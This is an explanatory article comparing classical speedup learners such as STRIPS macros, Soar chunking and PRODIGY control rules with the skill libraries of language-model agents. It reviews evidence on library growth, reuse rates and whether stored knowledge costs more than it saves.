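# Do the failures of classical speedup learning recur in the skill libraries of language-model agents?

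## What were speedup learners, and what is an agent's skill library?

Speedup learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the problems it has already solved to solve later ones with less work. The program starts with all the domain knowledge a solution needs, and learning only puts that knowledge into a form that shortens later searches. The idea goes back to STRIPS, a robot planner of the early 1970s. Research peaked in the 1980s and early 1990s, when much of the work centred on two problem solvers, Soar and PRODIGY.

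Since 2023, programmers have built something that looks rather similar on top of large language models. An agent (a language model that acts in a loop through code or software tools) saves a procedure that worked and reuses it on similar tasks. The saved procedure is a *skill*, which can consist of program code, written instructions or both. A *skill library* is a store of skills and the agent's means of finding and using them.

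Classical speedup learners ran into well-documented problems as they stored more knowledge. How far those problems should recur in agents' skill libraries depends on how similarly the two kinds of system work, which is easiest to see in a small example.

### A tower of three blocks

The field's standard toy problem is the blocks world, which consists of some blocks, a table, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. A block with nothing on top of it is *clear*, and the hand can lift only clear blocks. Suppose block A sits on block C, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions. The hand unstacks A from C, puts A down on the table, picks up B, stacks B on C, picks up A, and stacks A on B.

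A planner has to find that sequence by search. Several actions are possible at every step, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A computer can easily solve a problem with three blocks but may struggle with thirty. Speedup learners tried to limit this growth by saving information from finished searches, and they differed in what they saved.

### What a macro-operator learner stores

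The simplest thing to save is a piece of the plan. A *macro-operator* is a stored sequence of actions that the planner then treats as a single action. *A review of machine learning for automated planning* (Jiménez, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with the first two actions of the plan above, unstacking a block and putting it down.

Planners of this family describe each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before it), its add effects (the facts it makes true) and its delete effects (the facts it makes false). To glue action 1 to action 2, the learner computes the same three lists for the pair:

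- pre(1,2) = (pre(1) ∪ pre(2)) − add(1)
- add(1,2) = (add(1) ∪ add(2)) − del(2)
- del(1,2) = (del(1) ∪ del(2)) − add(2)

Unstacking block x from block y requires that x is on y, x is clear and the hand is empty. Putting x down requires that the hand holds x. Unstacking already puts x in the hand, so the first formula removes this condition from the macro's preconditions, leaving only those of unstacking. The macro leaves x on the table, y clear and the hand empty. With this macro, the planner solves the tower problem in five steps.

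To choose which sequences to save, the learner typically cuts its past solutions into short runs of actions, sometimes allowing a few irrelevant actions in between, and keeps the runs that occur most often. STRIPS, the first system to learn macros, reused its earlier solution plans in this way. Each macro shortens the path to some goals, but it also gives the planner one more option to consider at each step.

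### What Soar stores

Soar dates from the early 1980s and is still in use. It is a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed framework for building agents that reason with if-then rules over a working memory of current facts. Its learning mechanism, *chunking*, saves rules instead of the sequences a macro learner saves. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how chunking works, and the description applies to the tower problem with little change.

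Laird's version of the blocks world has coarser moves, with one operator taking a block off another and putting it on the table. In the starting position, A can go to the table, A can go onto B, or B can go onto A. If Soar has rules that propose all three moves but no rule that ranks them, it cannot choose, and this deadlock is called an *impasse*.

Soar responds by opening a *substate* (older papers call it a subgoal), a separate workspace for deciding between the moves. There it tries each move on an internal model of the blocks. Moving A to the table leads to the finished tower in two further moves, B onto C and then A onto B; the other two first moves take longer. The substate therefore returns a *result* to the original state, a preference for moving A to the table. Soar then chooses that move, which resolves the impasse.

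Chunking starts as soon as the result appears. Soar has recorded which rules fired in the substate and which facts each one tested, and it now works backwards through that record from the rule that created the preference. Any fact from the original state that this rule tested becomes a condition of the new rule. If a fact existed only in the substate, such as B resting on C in the imagined position, Soar goes back to the rule that produced it and examines the facts that rule tested, repeating this until only facts about the original state remain. The new rule, or *chunk*, has those facts as its conditions and the preference as its action. For the tower, the chunk would be roughly "if the goal is X on Y and Y on Z, and X is now on Z, and X and Y are clear, then prefer moving X to the table". It doesn't mention the colour of the blocks, because no rule in the substate tested it. The next time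 such a position comes up, the chunk fires at once and no impasse arises.

*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, says that one rule firing can replace hundreds in this way. How general the chunk is depends on how much the record contains. Soar 9.4 recorded little more than the values that had matched, and an agent that did column subtraction learned 1,263 rules, each tied to particular digits. Soar 9.6 also records the variables and constraints in the rules that fired, and the same agent learns eight rules.

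### What PRODIGY stores

Soar's backward trace is closely related to *explanation-based learning* (EBL), which generalizes from a single example by keeping only the conditions used to explain its success. *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, by Chaudhry and Holder, works through the textbook example of a cup, here a light, red object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. The learner also has a *domain theory*, its knowledge of how the domain works, with rules such as "a cup is anything stable, liftable and open" and "a thing with a flat bottom is stable". From this theory it proves that the object is a cup, using the flat bottom, the handle, the light weight and the hollow. The proof doesn't use the colour, so the resulting rule also covers blue cups.

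PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, applies this method to its own decisions. At each step it chooses which branch of the search to extend, which goal to work on, which operator to use and which objects to apply it to. A *control rule* guides one of these decisions. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes select and reject rules, which prune the search, from prefer rules, which only change the order in which the planner explores the remaining options.

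In the tower example, suppose PRODIGY starts with the goal of getting A onto B. It lifts A off C and puts it on B, which achieves that goal. The next goal is to get B onto C, but A is now on top of B. PRODIGY has to take A off, put B on C, and then put A back on B. The plan achieves the first goal twice and takes eight actions when six would be enough.

A module of PRODIGY picks instructive episodes out of the search trace. According to Zito-Wolf's review of Steven Minton's book on the system (*Book Review*, 1991), the module looks for choices that succeeded, failed, turned out to be the only workable ones, or undid something already achieved. The tower supplies an example of the last kind. PRODIGY then constructs a proof that the episode had to go wrong, which requires a theory of the planner as well as of the blocks. Minton and Carbonell describe such a combined theory in *Strategies for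 Learning Search Control Rules*. The hand can move B only while B is clear, and B is not clear once A sits on it, so a planner that puts A on B first must take A off again to get B onto C. The proof doesn't depend on where A started, so that detail is dropped, and variables replace the block names. The result is a rule that Chaudhry and Holder give as typical of PRODIGY: if X on Y and Y on Z are both goals, achieve Y on Z first.

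People who know the blocks world write much the same rule by hand. For example, the rule file by Minton, Knoblock and colleagues (1989) includes BOTTOM-UP-CONSTRUCTION, which rejects one of two competing stacking goals.

As Zito-Wolf puts it, macros reduce the depth of a search and control rules reduce its width. A chunk may reduce either, depending on the impasse that produced it.

### Voyager's library of programs

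Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, was the first language-model agent with a well-known skill library. Players gather raw materials and make them into tools, and better tools let them gather better materials. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 for most of the thinking and did not change the model's weights, so the agent could store what it learned only in the library. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, divides the system into three agents, one that sets tasks, one that writes code, and one that critiques the outcome.

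Each round begins with GPT-4 proposing a task, such as making a stone shovel. Its prompt contains a description of the player's surroundings and possessions, a list of completed and failed tasks, and an instruction to discover as many different things as possible without attempting anything too hard. GPT-4 then receives a second prompt to write a JavaScript program for the task, with advice to keep the function generic because later functions will build on it.

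The program then runs in the game, and it often fails at first. In one example from the paper, the game reported that the player needed two more sticks to make the shovel and two more planks to make the sticks. That report went into the next prompt, and the revised program first counted the sticks and planks, then cut down a tree if there were too few. Errors from the code interpreter also go into the prompt, such as a call for an "acacia axe", which Minecraft does not have. A separate copy of GPT-4 compares the player's state with the task to judge whether the program has succeeded, and offers suggestions if it has not. This critic was sometimes wrong. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager drops the task and asks for another.

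Once the critic approves a program, Voyager adds it to the library. The smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and another model converts the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The library stores the program under this embedding. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to tackle it, Voyager embeds that advice together with feedback from the game, and the library returns the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. Voyager includes these programs in the prompt for the next piece of code, which can call them as functions.

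Wang and colleagues also ran Voyager without the library, testing each version three times. Both versions made wooden, stone and iron tools in every run, and the difference in speed was small at first. On average, they reached wooden tools after 6 prompting rounds with the library and 7 without it, stone tools after 11 and 9, and iron tools after 21 and 29. Only the full system made a diamond tool within the limit of 160 rounds, in one of its three runs.

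A second test bears more directly on reuse. The researchers emptied the player's inventory, moved it to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks with a limit of 50 rounds. With the library, Voyager completed all twelve attempts; without it, eleven. The gain was mostly in speed:

| Task | Rounds without library | Rounds with library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
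| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| Compass | 26 | 18 |

The researchers also gave the library to AutoGPT, an open-source agent that splits a goal into subgoals. AutoGPT had failed all twelve attempts without the library and completed four with it. These samples are tiny, and the model was the GPT-4 of March 2023, which is much weaker than today's models, so the figures are of historical interest. They do establish that programs saved in one world could reduce work in another. Other parts of the system also mattered. The number of different items Voyager found fell by 93% when random tasks replaced the chosen ones, and by 73% without the critic. The library depends on both, because the choice of tasks determines what the agent practises and the critic determines what it keeps.

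### Skills as folders

Since 2025, coding agents, which work on a programmer's files and run commands, have used a simpler arrangement in which each skill is a folder. Anthropic developed it and, as API Evangelist recounts, released it as an open standard that many other agent products have since adopted. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires each folder to contain a file named SKILL.md and also allows scripts the agent can run, reference documents, templates and data.

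SKILL.md begins with a short block of labelled fields. Two are required, a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose with light formatting. When the agent starts up, it copies the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before any request, and leaves the instructions on disk. It opens the full text, which is called *loading* the skill, only when a task seems to call for the skill, and it opens further documents only if the instructions point to them. This process is called *progressive disclosure*.

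Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF files. Its model Claude already understood PDFs well enough but had limited ability to change them, for instance by filling in a form. The skill's description is in the model's prompt from the start. If a user asks for a completed tax form, the model recognizes that the skill fits, loads its instructions and follows them, running a script where they call for one. If the user asks for a poem instead, the description remains in the prompt, but the model doesn't load anything else from the skill's folder.

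Voyager wrote all its skills itself, from its own successes. An agent or a person can write a SKILL.md file, and a person can also download one written by someone else. Voyager uses vector search to narrow the library to five candidates before GPT-4 sees any of them, whereas a coding agent's model reads all the descriptions and picks the candidates itself.

### How the parts correspond

Each of these systems stores items that specify what to do and when to do it, and has a mechanism for applying them to a task.

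| Stored item | When to use it | What it does | What picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-operator | Preconditions, merged from its steps | Runs a fixed sequence of actions | The planner's search |
| Soar chunk | Conditions from the backward trace | Adds a result, such as a preference | The rule matcher, which fires every rule that fits |
| PRODIGY control rule | If-part from the proof | Selects, rejects or prefers an option | The planner, at each decision |
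| Voyager skill | Embedded description | Runs a program | Vector search, then the model |
| SKILL.md skill | Name and description | Gives instructions, sometimes with scripts | The model |

Skill libraries do resemble speedup learners, but they differ greatly in a way the second column doesn't show. The conditions of a macro, a chunk or a control rule are yes-or-no tests that a program can run on the current facts. The learner derived them from the actions, trace or proof that made the item work. A skill's description is prose that a model or a person wrote about the skill. It may be apt or careless, and the procedure's success doesn't guarantee that the description names the right circumstances. Matching therefore depends on resemblance or on a model's judgement.

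### Speed and success

The systems also differ in purpose. Chaudhry and Holder observe that a problem solver that does not learn will solve the same problem in the same way, and in about the same time, on every attempt. Learning was meant to reduce that time. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1989), in *Explanation-based learning*, judged PRODIGY's rules by the total search time they saved. Zito-Wolf reports that the rules cut that time by a factor of two to three on block stacking, robot navigation and job-shop scheduling, close to what hand-written rules achieved. Given enough time, the planner could in principle have found the same solutions without the rules.

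The qualifiers "in principle" and "given time" both matter there. PRODIGY's first planner could not interleave the steps of different subplans, and Veloso and colleagues call it incomplete, meaning that it could not find some solutions however long it ran. They also warn that a bad select or reject rule can prune away the only solution. And on a large enough problem, an exponential search takes too long to be practical. Still, the experimenters mainly measured time.

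For agents, researchers mainly measure whether the task gets done. A model that does not know how to fill in a PDF form will not necessarily work it out by thinking longer, and a skill may supply the fact it lacks. This puts skills outside speedup learning in the strict sense. Zito-Wolf stressed that explanation-based learning could learn only what its existing knowledge already implied. A text file can hold whatever its author knows. Bad skills can also do a different kind of harm from bad macros. A useless macro usually slowed the planner down, but a misleading skill can make an agent fail at a task it would have managed alone.

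Voyager falls somewhere between the two. Its library mainly saved rounds of prompting, which is speedup by any definition, but when rounds are limited, a faster agent also finishes more tasks. Many later experiments set a similar limit on steps, tokens or money, so a higher success rate can result from greater speed.

The classical literature describes four ways stored knowledge went wrong. In *proliferation*, the number of stored items grew faster than their use. The *utility problem* arose when keeping and testing the items took more resources than they saved, and PRODIGY addressed it by estimating whether each rule saved more than it used. *Over-generalization* produced items with conditions so weak that the problem solver applied them where they did not hold. An *inherited error* was a fault in an item that the learner had built from false or incomplete knowledge.

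## Do skill libraries fill up with entries that are hardly used again?

Speedup learners and agents with skill libraries both save items before it is clear whether a similar problem will come up again. By default, Soar keeps every chunk forever, and Voyager keeps every program that its critic approves. *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar* (Kennedy and De Jong, 2003) quotes a 1972 warning by the STRIPS researchers Fikes, Hart and Nilsson that a planner could end up "swamped by the ever-increasing repertoire of stored plans".

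Measuring proliferation requires counting both how many items the learner saved and how often it used each one afterwards, because a large store isn't necessarily a bad one. Researchers have often published only the number saved.

### How often Soar used its chunks

Kennedy and De Jong could not find any figures on how many of Soar's chunks ever fired again, although Soar was by then about twenty years old. Many Soar researchers left learning switched off because chunking made the program's behaviour harder to follow.

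Kennedy and De Jong added counters to Soar and gave it long series of problems in several domains. In one, Soar solved 400 simple physics problems about the velocity of an accelerating object and the distance it covers. In another, it learned to classify chess endgames from 500 examples and was then tested on 1,000 cases. In a third, it controlled a tank in a simulated battle, where each choice of action counted as a problem.

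| | Physics | Chess endgames | Tank battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks saved | 1,373 | 500 | 4,437 |
| Fired at least once | 756 (55%) | 228 (46%) | 2,591 (58%) |
| Fired at least twice | 689 (50%) | 143 (29%) | 1,864 (42%) |
| Fired at least three times | 186 (14%) | 107 (21%) | 1,662 (37%) |
| Fired more than ten times | 31 (2%) | 66 (13%) | 1,130 (25%) |

Roughly half the chunks never fired, and even these figures probably overstate reuse. In the physics domain, most of the chunks that fired on a given problem were ones Soar had only just built. A chunk that Soar builds while trying out a move fires as soon as Soar actually makes the move. The table counts these firings, which occur on the same problem that produced the chunk, together with firings on later problems. This may be why the physics column drops steeply between two firings and three. Still, chunks from every part of the run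 kept firing, and older ones made up a growing share of those that fired as the run went on.

The number of chunks sometimes stopped rising. Four blocks allow 5,329 different blocks-world problems, but in each of five runs of 500 random problems, Soar built its last chunk between problem 13 and problem 76. Kennedy and De Jong attribute this to the chunks being general enough to cover problems Soar had not yet seen. With three blocks, Soar also stopped building chunks early, and it used all 13 it had learned.

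The opposite case is Dispatcher-Soar, a program that routed messages through an office network. Its developer, Bob Doorenbos, wanted as many chunks as possible in order to test a faster matching method, so he never let a problem repeat. After 6,550 problems the program had 113,938 chunks, about 17 per problem. Kennedy and De Jong later divided his data into the 20 kinds of subproblem that the program worked on. Even though no problem repeated, only nine kinds were still producing chunks by the end, seven at a steady rate and two at a slowing one. Learning had stopped in another nine, and the remaining two had never produced a chunk.

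A learner also needs more items when each one is more specific. Kennedy and Trafton's *Long-Term Symbolic Learning in Soar and ACT-R* compares the two cognitive architectures on the 30 three-block problems that a single move can solve. Soar's rules applied to any blocks in a given arrangement, whereas ACT-R's rules named particular blocks. Soar learned eight rules, the last of them on problem 15. ACT-R learned between 34 and 37, about one for each of the 30 problems, and was still adding rules at problem 1,751. Generality kept Soar's store small, but Soar used only four of its eight rules in each run, while ACT-R used about three-quarters of its own.

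### Macros and control rules

Less data survives on macro-operators. According to Kennedy and De Jong, Glenn Iba's MACLEARN (1989) rejected a new macro if it duplicated an old one or was too long. After a set of training problems, Iba deleted by hand the remaining macros that had contributed nothing to the solutions. He normally kept a macro that had been used even once, so some macros had evidently never been used.

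PRODIGY also filtered its control rules in two stages. It first estimated from the training example whether a rule would be worth having, and 69 rules passed in one reported domain. Minton then measured the effect of those rules on later problems and found only 19 useful. Kennedy and Trafton describe a 1988 experiment by Markovitch and Scott in which a system that had learned macros from 5,000 problems performed best after the researchers removed about 90% of the macros. These filters measured value as well as use, so the figures are not directly comparable with Soar's, but they suggest that a successful solution is weak evidence that its parts are worth keeping.

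### Lemmas that appear in one proof

Language-model researchers took up the same idea under the name *library learning*. A model writes helper functions or lemmas as it solves problems and stores them for later problems. LEGO-Prover does this for mathematics. It is given a theorem and a proof in ordinary English, and must produce a formal proof that the program Isabelle can check. One group of processes, the prover, writes the proofs with lemmas from the library in its prompt. A second group, the evolver, tries to prove lemmas that the prover has requested and rewrites old lemmas to make them more useful.

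TroVE builds a library of Python functions for calculation problems. For each problem, a model writes 15 programs: five from scratch, five that define a new helper function, and five that import a function from the library. TroVE then takes the most common answer. The papers on both systems report better accuracy than systems without a library had achieved.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether the libraries were responsible for the improvement. They counted a lemma as reused once if it occurred in two solutions, twice if it occurred in three, and so on. They searched for verbatim matches of the whole lemma and for matches of its name alone, which allowed for changes to its text.

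LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas in four experiments on Olympiad-style problems. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were in the prompts that led to successful proofs. One lemma appeared verbatim in two proofs. Six appeared by name in two proofs, and none in three.

TroVE's logs were not public, so the researchers reran the system on 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. TroVE prunes its library as it runs, and the final libraries contained only 15 functions in total. Two of these were reused in correct solutions, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once. LEGO-Prover had thousands of idle entries, while TroVE had almost no accumulation but also almost no reuse, so pruning can keep a library small without making it more useful.

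To find out what produced the gains, the researchers disabled reuse. They gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own library, so no lemma could pass between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved one fewer than the original. For TroVE, they replaced the five importing programs with extra programs of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant on two. They suggested that LEGO-Prover gained from retrying failed lemmas and TroVE from voting among many samples. The LEGO-Prover test is too small to be strong evidence alone, but its result is consistent with the reuse counts.

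The original LEGO-Prover paper had already conceded that many lemmas "cannot be directly reused" and argued that they help by giving the model examples to imitate. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with a looser measure. They calculated the smallest share of a lemma's words that must be deleted or replaced for the rest to appear, in order, within a proof. The measure ignores extra words in between, since a lemma is normally a small part of a proof. A low share means that the model probably adapted the lemma.

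With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover found 189 proofs over three runs. Thirteen contained a lemma copied verbatim from the prompt, and 47 contained a lemma's name, so the model could evidently use the lemmas it was given. But none of the 583 lemmas in those prompts appeared verbatim in the proofs of two different theorems. One lemma's name did appear in two, in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic repairs then replaced. The researchers also measured how closely lemmas resembled the proofs. Lemmas from the prompt resembled a proof more closely than other lemmas in the library did, which is a sign of imitation, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers required a resemblance to two different proofs.

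They also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation as one by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library, and fourteen times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. Given equal numbers of attempts on a fifth of the test set, LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler system 23.1%. Given equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, and the difference between the two systems was within the noise.

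TroVE's gain shrank in much the same way. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the baseline 15 attempts per question, the same number as TroVE. The baseline's accuracy was 24%, twice what TroVE's developers had reported for it. TroVE reached 22%, or 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it chose among answers. The one-point advantage was not significant.

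These results are strong evidence against two systems that used models that are now old and, in TroVE's case, very small. They don't show whether any library could have helped. After looking through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that its questions are too varied for a library of Python functions, and that standard packages already contain most of what the questions share.

### A test built from related tasks

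*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 166 office tasks in 20 families of eight or nine. The tasks within each family do share a structure, because they follow the same abstract workflow with different content. In one family, each task involves looking up figures in a spreadsheet, calculating weighted risk scores and checking the workbook, but the data may come from a hospital, a port or a cloud-computing service.

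An agent starts each family of tasks with an empty library and works through the tasks in order of difficulty. After each task, the model receives a record of what the agent did and a description of any errors found by an automatic checker. It then writes a *patch*, which can add, rewrite or delete skills, and the agent uses the patched library in the next task. Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models this way and compared each model's performance with and without skills.

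| Model | Skills per family | Tasks in which it opened a skill | Success without skills | Change with skills (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.05 | 46% | 62.65% | +8.43 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.50 | 33% | 28.31% | +6.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 | 73% | 49.40% | +6.02 |
| GPT 5.4 | 1.05 | 81% | 33.13% | +3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.50 | 61% | 58.43% | +2.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.50 | 67% | 55.42% | +0.60 |
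| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.55 | 53% | 56.63% | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.60 | 51% | 37.35% | −0.60 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 5.45 | 12% | 45.18% | −0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 5.20 | 67% | 24.70% | −0.60 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 1.10 | 85% | 52.41% | −6.02 |

Opus 4.6 completed 118 tasks, up from 104, using about one skill per family. The three models with the largest libraries each completed one task fewer than before (a change of −0.60 points), so their libraries had no measurable effect.

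Zhao and colleagues call the growth of these libraries *skill inflation*. The models summarized nearly every task as a new skill, and the skills overlapped, even though the instructions for writing patches required every model to update an existing skill where one already covered the capability. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote roughly two skills for every three tasks, but it opened a stored skill in only 20 of the 166 tasks, an average of one task per family.

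Qwen3-Coder-480B had nearly as many skills and opened at least one skill in two-thirds of its tasks, again without any gain. An inflated library can thus contain both skills that an agent ignores and skills that it reads without benefit. Counting how often skills are opened identifies only the ignored ones.

A compact library does not guarantee better performance either. GPT 5.3 Codex tended to fold each new variant of a task into one evolving skill, and it opened a skill more often than any other model, yet it completed ten fewer tasks than it did without skills. Zhao and colleagues found that models differed most in whether they could repair a bad skill, which is a separate problem from having too many skills. Across all eleven models, the correlation between the number of skills and the gain is about −0.3, which is weak for so few cases. The counts are slightly uncertain because Zhao and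 colleagues define them in one place as the skills a model created and in another as the skills it retained.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast between models. It gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, and let them revise their skills after every task. GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. GPT-5.3-Codex had the largest average gain, although it had lost ground in SkillFlow.

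Much of that gain may have had little to do with skills. In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 with their earlier work and feedback in the prompt but no way to write skills. The average score was 0.585 out of 1, compared with 0.582 with a skill library and 0.469 for agents that started every task afresh. The library was at least as good wherever a task had one exact answer, but keeping the earlier work in the prompt usually did better on open-ended tasks. When Zhao and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the full record of earlier attempts instead of skills, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 63% with no history. The two tests used different tasks and presented the history differently, so it is hard to say in general whether writing skills works better than keeping the history in the prompt.

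### What newer agents reuse

More recent agents do reuse some of what they store. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models control simulated robots by writing programs, and save useful pieces of code for later tasks. The models practised in other simulators before attempting a set of 105 tasks called RoboLab. In the first half of RoboLab, Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times over three runs. One skill, for gripping a bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs.

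Skills were used very unevenly. The most popular tenth accounted for 40 to 68% of all uses, and final programs used only 16 to 21% of the skill files in a run's library. DeepSeek-v4-flash never reused 51 to 71% of the skills it wrote, and Gemini-3.6-flash called most of its skills just once. General code for moving the arm and gripping objects transferred from one simulator to another, but solutions to whole tasks did not.

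These libraries helped even though much of their code was idle. Wang and colleagues gave agents with and without a library the same working time on each task and repeated the runs. On sets of tasks where a model succeeded between 30 and 80% of the time without a library, adding one raised the success rate by 12 points on average. The gain was about one point where the model already succeeded more than 80% of the time, and three where it succeeded less than 30%. The library therefore still helped when both agents had equal time, whereas the gain examined in the TroVE audits vanished once the baseline had equal resources.

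Agents also use stored skills heavily on websites, where the same forms and menus recur. In *SkillAny* (2026), an agent based on GPT-4.1 called stored skills in 31% of its steps on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and in 56% on a shopping site. These averages include early tasks, when the library was still empty. However, a few popular skills could account for most of the calls, so the averages don't show how much of the library was reused.

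### Why entries go unused

An entry may rarely be reused because it is too specific to fit a second task, or because it duplicates another entry that the agent uses instead. The tasks may also have so little in common that no entry could serve two of them.

A lack of common structure is a reasonable explanation for TroVE's results on MATH, and it fits the parts of Dispatcher-Soar that never stopped producing chunks. It can't explain inflation in SkillFlow, where the tasks in each family were designed to share a workflow. It also doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex, which worked through the same tasks in the same order. Guan and colleagues labelled the abilities each task required, regardless of its place in the sequence. By their main measure, 69.5% of tasks that could have drawn on an earlier one required at least one ability that had come up before.

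There is better evidence that entries are too specific. In SEAR, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 46.9% of the RoboLab tasks without a library and on 42.4% with its own. With libraries written by Opus 5 and Kimi-k3, it succeeded on 60.6% and 55.7%, respectively. The model and tasks were the same, so the differences came from the libraries' contents. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, and it kept adjusting thresholds from old tasks after they had failed in new scenes. The other two libraries held more general routines, such as how to close the gripper around an object of unknown width. The libraries also differed in quality, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of specificity.

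Public skills seem to have the same weakness. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 SKILL.md files from 20,556 code repositories and concluded that many came from a single task, project or conversation. However, their evidence comes from the files, not from records of agents using them.

Duplicates are common too. Besides the overlapping skills in SkillFlow, each SEAR run left between 96 and 133 skills that newer versions had replaced, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues noticed redundant lemmas in LEGO-Prover's prompts. It isn't clear from these counts whether the remaining entries would be used more if duplicates were merged. Duplicates may often arise because skills are so specific. If an agent writes separate skills for two similar spreadsheet tasks, each with its own file names and cell ranges, it ends up with two nearly identical skills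 that both fit a third task badly.

Soar has some protection against this kind of duplication. A chunk prevents the impasse that produced it from recurring, so Soar has nothing from which to build a second chunk. This is how learning could end after a few dozen blocks-world problems. An agent that writes a patch after every task has no equivalent protection. The model can write a new skill even when an old one has just handled the task, and it can find out that the new skill is superfluous only by reading the library itself.

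## Can a skill library cost more than it saves?

An unused item takes up little disk space, but it can still do harm because a problem solver has to check whether each stored item fits the current situation, even if it turns out not to. PRODIGY's developers recognized this problem early. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, required that the cumulative benefit of applying a piece of control knowledge exceed the cumulative effort of testing whether it applies.

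Steven Minton turned this requirement into a formula:

utility = (average savings × application frequency) − average match cost

The average savings are the mean search time a rule saves when it applies. The application frequency is the share of tests in which it applies, and the average match cost is the mean time a test takes. Suppose a rule takes 5 milliseconds to test and saves 200 milliseconds when it applies. If it applies in 10% of tests, the planner saves an average of 15 milliseconds per test (200 × 0.10 − 5). If it applies in only 2%, the planner loses an average of 1 millisecond per test, even though the rule is correct.

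Earlier researchers in explanation-based learning had mostly considered whether a rule's conditions used simple terms that a program could test directly. According to Zito-Wolf, Minton thought this was inadequate because a rule made entirely of simple tests can still take longer to check than the search it prevents would take.

### What PRODIGY's rules saved

*COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) describes how PRODIGY estimated the terms of the formula while it worked. PRODIGY estimated a rule's savings from a single example and credited that amount each time the rule applied, but it measured the match cost directly. It discarded a rule once the rule's accumulated cost exceeded its accumulated savings. It typically kept about 20% of the rules it generated.

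Minton's experiments covered three domains and several hundred randomly generated problems. In each domain, PRODIGY first learned rules from selected training problems. In a settling phase, it then continued to discard rules but learned no new ones. Finally, Minton tested it on problems of increasing difficulty. Zito-Wolf concluded from Minton's data that the twofold to threefold speedup depended both on discarding rules and on *compression*, which simplified the conditions of each new rule to make them faster to test.

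Oren Etzioni later ran PRODIGY on Minton's problem sets, with about 100 problems per domain and a limit of 150 seconds per problem. Etzioni and Etzioni (1994), in *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Speedup Learning Experiments*, give the total times in seconds, with the number of unsolved problems in brackets:

| Domain | No control rules | Learned rules | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 2,182 (12) | 139 (0) | 46 (0) |
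| Robot navigation | 4,347 (18) | 292 (0) | 193 (0) |
| Job-shop scheduling | 4,391 (23) | 1,262 (6) | 948 (4) |

The learned rules cut the total time by a factor of about 16 in block stacking, 15 in robot navigation and 3.5 in scheduling. The first two factors are much larger than the two to three that Zito-Wolf reports, probably in good part because of the unsolved problems. If each unsolved problem counts as 150 seconds, the 12 in block stacking account for 1,800 of the 2,182 seconds for the planner without rules. That planner averaged a little over 4 seconds on the problems it solved, about three times the average of about 1.4 seconds for the planner with learned rules on the full set.

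A time limit can determine whether learning appears to help. *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL* (Segre, Elkan and Russell, 1991) illustrates this with an invented experiment on five problems. Learning slows the solver on three of the easier problems but cuts the time for the hardest from 6 seconds to about 1. A problem that reaches the time limit counts as having taken exactly that long, so a limit below 6 seconds understates the reduction on the hardest problem.

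| Time limit per problem | Total without learning | Total with learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 s | 2.98 s |
| 1.5 seconds | 3.00 s | 3.48 s |
| 3 seconds | 4.50 s | 3.61 s |
| Long enough to solve all five | 7.50 s | 3.61 s |

Learning seems to make the solver 19% slower with a time limit of 1 second, but makes it 20% faster with a limit of 3 seconds. Leaving out the unsolved problems doesn't fix this, because learning often helps most on problems that the original solver could not finish. In the same example, comparing only the problems that both versions solve within 1 second makes the solver with learning look 62% slower.

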